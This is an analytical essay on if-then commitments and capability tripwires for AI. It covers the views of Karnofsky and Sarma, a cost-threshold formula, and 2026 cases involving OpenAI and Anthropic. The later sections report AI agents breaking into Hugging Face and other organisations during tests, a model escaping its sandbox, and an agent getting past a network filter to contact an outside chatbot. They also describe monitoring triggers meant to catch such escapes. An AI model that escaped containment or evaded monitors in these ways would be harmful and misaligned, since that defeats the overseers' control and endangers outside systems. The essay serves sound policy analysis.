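*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends if-then commitments. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will prevent users from getting that help. It would also promise to delay the model's release or stop developing it if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability a tripwire.

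The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a commitment to add safeguards if it gains a particular dangerous ability. Someone who expects the ability next year will expect strict safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never appear will expect the developer to do little more than run tests.

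Karnofsky wants a tripwire to meet five conditions:

- It comes from a plausible account of how AI could harm society.
- Adequate safeguards may be hard to put in place. If they are quick and cheap, developers should simply adopt them as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible.
- Without those safeguards, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
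- The description is specific enough to help testers design the hardest practical test of the ability.
- AI might gain the ability relatively soon.

The condition about damage is strict because it applies after society has had a chance to respond. AI that is very good at fraud might not qualify, since banks could react to the first cases by spending more on fraud detection.

Only the last two of Karnofsky's conditions, which concern precision and near-term probability, have close counterparts in Dafoe's criteria for indicators. Dafoe wanted to know what people could learn from an indicator, whereas Karnofsky also has to consider whether the action it triggers is worth the downsides.

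Karnofsky's six candidates include helping with biological weapons, rapidly discovering software vulnerabilities, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. The last is the most relevant to transformative AI. He chose it partly because it could give early warning of AI that does research and development in many other fields.

Karnofsky would pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that someone could run within about a year. In the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. A model that passed might still fail in the real world, but testers would have no practical way left to find out. He therefore thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act on that assumption.

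Testing directly for a tripwire ability is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the ability is close.

Companies have adopted much of this approach. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, every policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. As a model approached a threshold, the developer would protect the model from theft and restrict what users could do with it.

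Karnofsky helped develop the idea, but he does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. In his primer, he suggests that early commitments include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival that had made no such promise came close to building a more capable model.

### Reassessing without an automatic response

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to set triggers in advance, but they are wary of automatic "trip wires" and want triggers only to prompt a reassessment. AI has already passed professional exams, saturated tests designed to last for years, and attracted users extremely quickly, yet none of these milestones alone led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody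 can fully anticipate.

This history is weaker evidence against trip wires than it seems, because governments had not promised to act if AI passed a bar exam. It shows that milestones don't change policy on their own, which is a reason to attach commitments to them.

The blog post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws a much stronger conclusion from similar history. It lists promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI seemed to deceive its developers. AI has since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, so the post argues that companies should pause now. However, someone who writes the list afterwards can choose things that have already happened. People writing in 2020 might have chosen a different test, such as whether AI could play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

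Reassessment has its own weakness, because officials can decide that the evidence is still unclear and do nothing. Yudkowsky saw a similar habit among people who planned to donate to his research institute "next year", many of whom still had the same plan a year later.

### How likely the event has to be

How much evidence someone needs before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of acting when the target event is not near. Let L be the net loss from failing to act when it is near, meaning the harm that the action would have prevented minus the cost of the action. If p is the probability that the event is near, then acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not acting carries an expected loss of p × L. Acting is therefore better when

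p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At these values, an official can justify the step without thinking the event is likely.

Imagine that she starts with a 2% probability that transformative AI is near and then sees a weak indicator, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her probability rises to about 5.8%. The table uses invented costs to show what she should do:

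| Possible step | C | L | Act if the probability is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask AI companies for monthly figures on automated research | 1 | 100 | 1% | Act even before the signal |
| Recruit a permanent team of testers | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | Act after the signal |
| Stop companies from training their largest models for a year | 100 | 200 | 33% | Don't act yet |

An indicator can therefore be strong enough to trigger one action and far too weak to trigger another. The first row shows the situation that worries Yudkowsky, in which the official's probability is already above the threshold. Waiting for a sign would then be a mistake, however good the sign is.

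Whether she should recruit the testers depends on the quality of the indicator. In the earlier example, gaming reduced a likelihood ratio from 9 to 2.25. If her initial probability is 2%, the ungamed indicator would raise it to 15.5%, but the gamed one would raise it only to 4.4%, just below the level at which she should recruit them.

The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, but she can often wait and decide later. If better evidence will arrive in three months and she would still have time to prepare, she should usually demand a higher probability before taking a costly step that is hard to reverse. If three months is all the lead time she has, waiting is no better than doing nothing.

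People can also reach almost any conclusion by choosing a large enough L. If L is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million, and the official hardly needs an indicator. Sarma and colleagues warn that arguments about catastrophe can justify nearly unlimited precaution in this way. They add that C is easy to underestimate, because rules can burden small companies more than large ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research that nobody will ever know about.

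They nevertheless think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. A laboratory for testing dangerous models would still be useful if transformative AI arrived twenty years later than assumed, so fairly little would be lost by building it too early.

### OpenAI's critical threshold

The most important test of a preset threshold so far came in August 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the framework's original version allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "high" or lower.

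On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It tightened its controls without waiting for confirmation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could move them to more secure systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. Karnofsky recommends this kind of buffer.

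On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, so Sarma and colleagues' pessimism about trip wires doesn't fit this case very well. But OpenAI responded more mildly than a reader of the original framework might have expected. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed Astra's rating, according to its *Path to Astra*.

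OpenAI can fairly reply that the original rule concerned the risk remaining after safeguards, and that it had since revised the framework. But OpenAI decided whether Astra had reached the threshold, whether the safeguards were good enough, and what the framework required. In August it was already planning to update the framework again. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise much more easily when the company controls only one of these decisions.

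### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic originally promised to pause development or deployment if it couldn't meet its safety standards. Its February 2026 policy dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is similar to Karnofsky's escape clause, but he described the clause as protection against a situation he hoped was not imminent. In 2026, several companies have models of similar ability, so Anthropic may rarely have the lead its policy requires. The company can still measure whether a model has reached a threshold, but outsiders can no longer assume a pause will follow.

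Dropping the pledge might make the company's reports more candid, because a company that has to stop work when it reaches a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't reached it. The reports have not ended the arguments, though, and the company and Cotra disagree over the twofold-acceleration test even though its threshold is a number. Sarma and colleagues expect this kind of dispute.

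### What caused the pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and the evidence about Astra as background to the slowdown.

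*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents OpenAI's pause of some frontier training as a response to a model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was running. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the pause to a commitment to step in when models' abilities outpace the company's ability to keep them safe. It is hard to tell how much the escape and the commitment each contributed, but the commitment is much too vague for anyone to have predicted the pause from it.

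Later pauses had less to do with preset indicators. In late August Anthropic announced that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

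| Decision | What preceded it | Role of a preset indicator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tightens controls on Astra (August) | Evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level | Direct |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra | Partial, and hard to separate from the break-in |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training (August) | Break-ins during its own tests | None known |
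| OpenAI pauses training and tool use (September) | Agents getting past network controls or probing outside systems | None known |

Incidents were evidently more reliable than thresholds at getting companies to act. An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, and it creates legal and commercial pressure to respond. But it is a poor substitute for a leading indicator, since the harm has already begun. These incidents were also evidence about whether companies could control their models, which is a different question from whether AI was about to transform society.

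OpenAI chose the conditions for ending its September pause after the pause had begun, saying it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how it moved training offline and used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found several, including new routes to the internet. The effort was serious, but OpenAI still decided for itself when it had done enough.

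### Small automatic triggers and large decisions

OpenAI uses automatic or nearly automatic triggers on a smaller scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. Under rules OpenAI published in November, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

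These triggers make sense under the cost rule. Stopping one job for a few hours does little harm and is easy to reverse, while an escaped agent could do great damage, so OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms. While it runs, the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The 30-minute rule also rightly stops the work unless someone can show that it is safe to continue.

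No monitor can detect that transformative AI is near, and pausing a company's largest training runs is very expensive, so Sarma and colleagues are probably right that an indicator should lead to a reassessment. But the reassessment could include a default action. For example, once AI did more than half of a company's research, the company might have to delay its next major training run until an outside evaluator published a judgment, or for 60 days at most. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay, and nobody could avoid the decision by saying that the evidence was unclear.

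If only one company adopted this rule, it could lose ground to its rivals, a problem Anthropic's new policy also tries to avoid. For this reason, Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to need regulation eventually, and probably international coordination.
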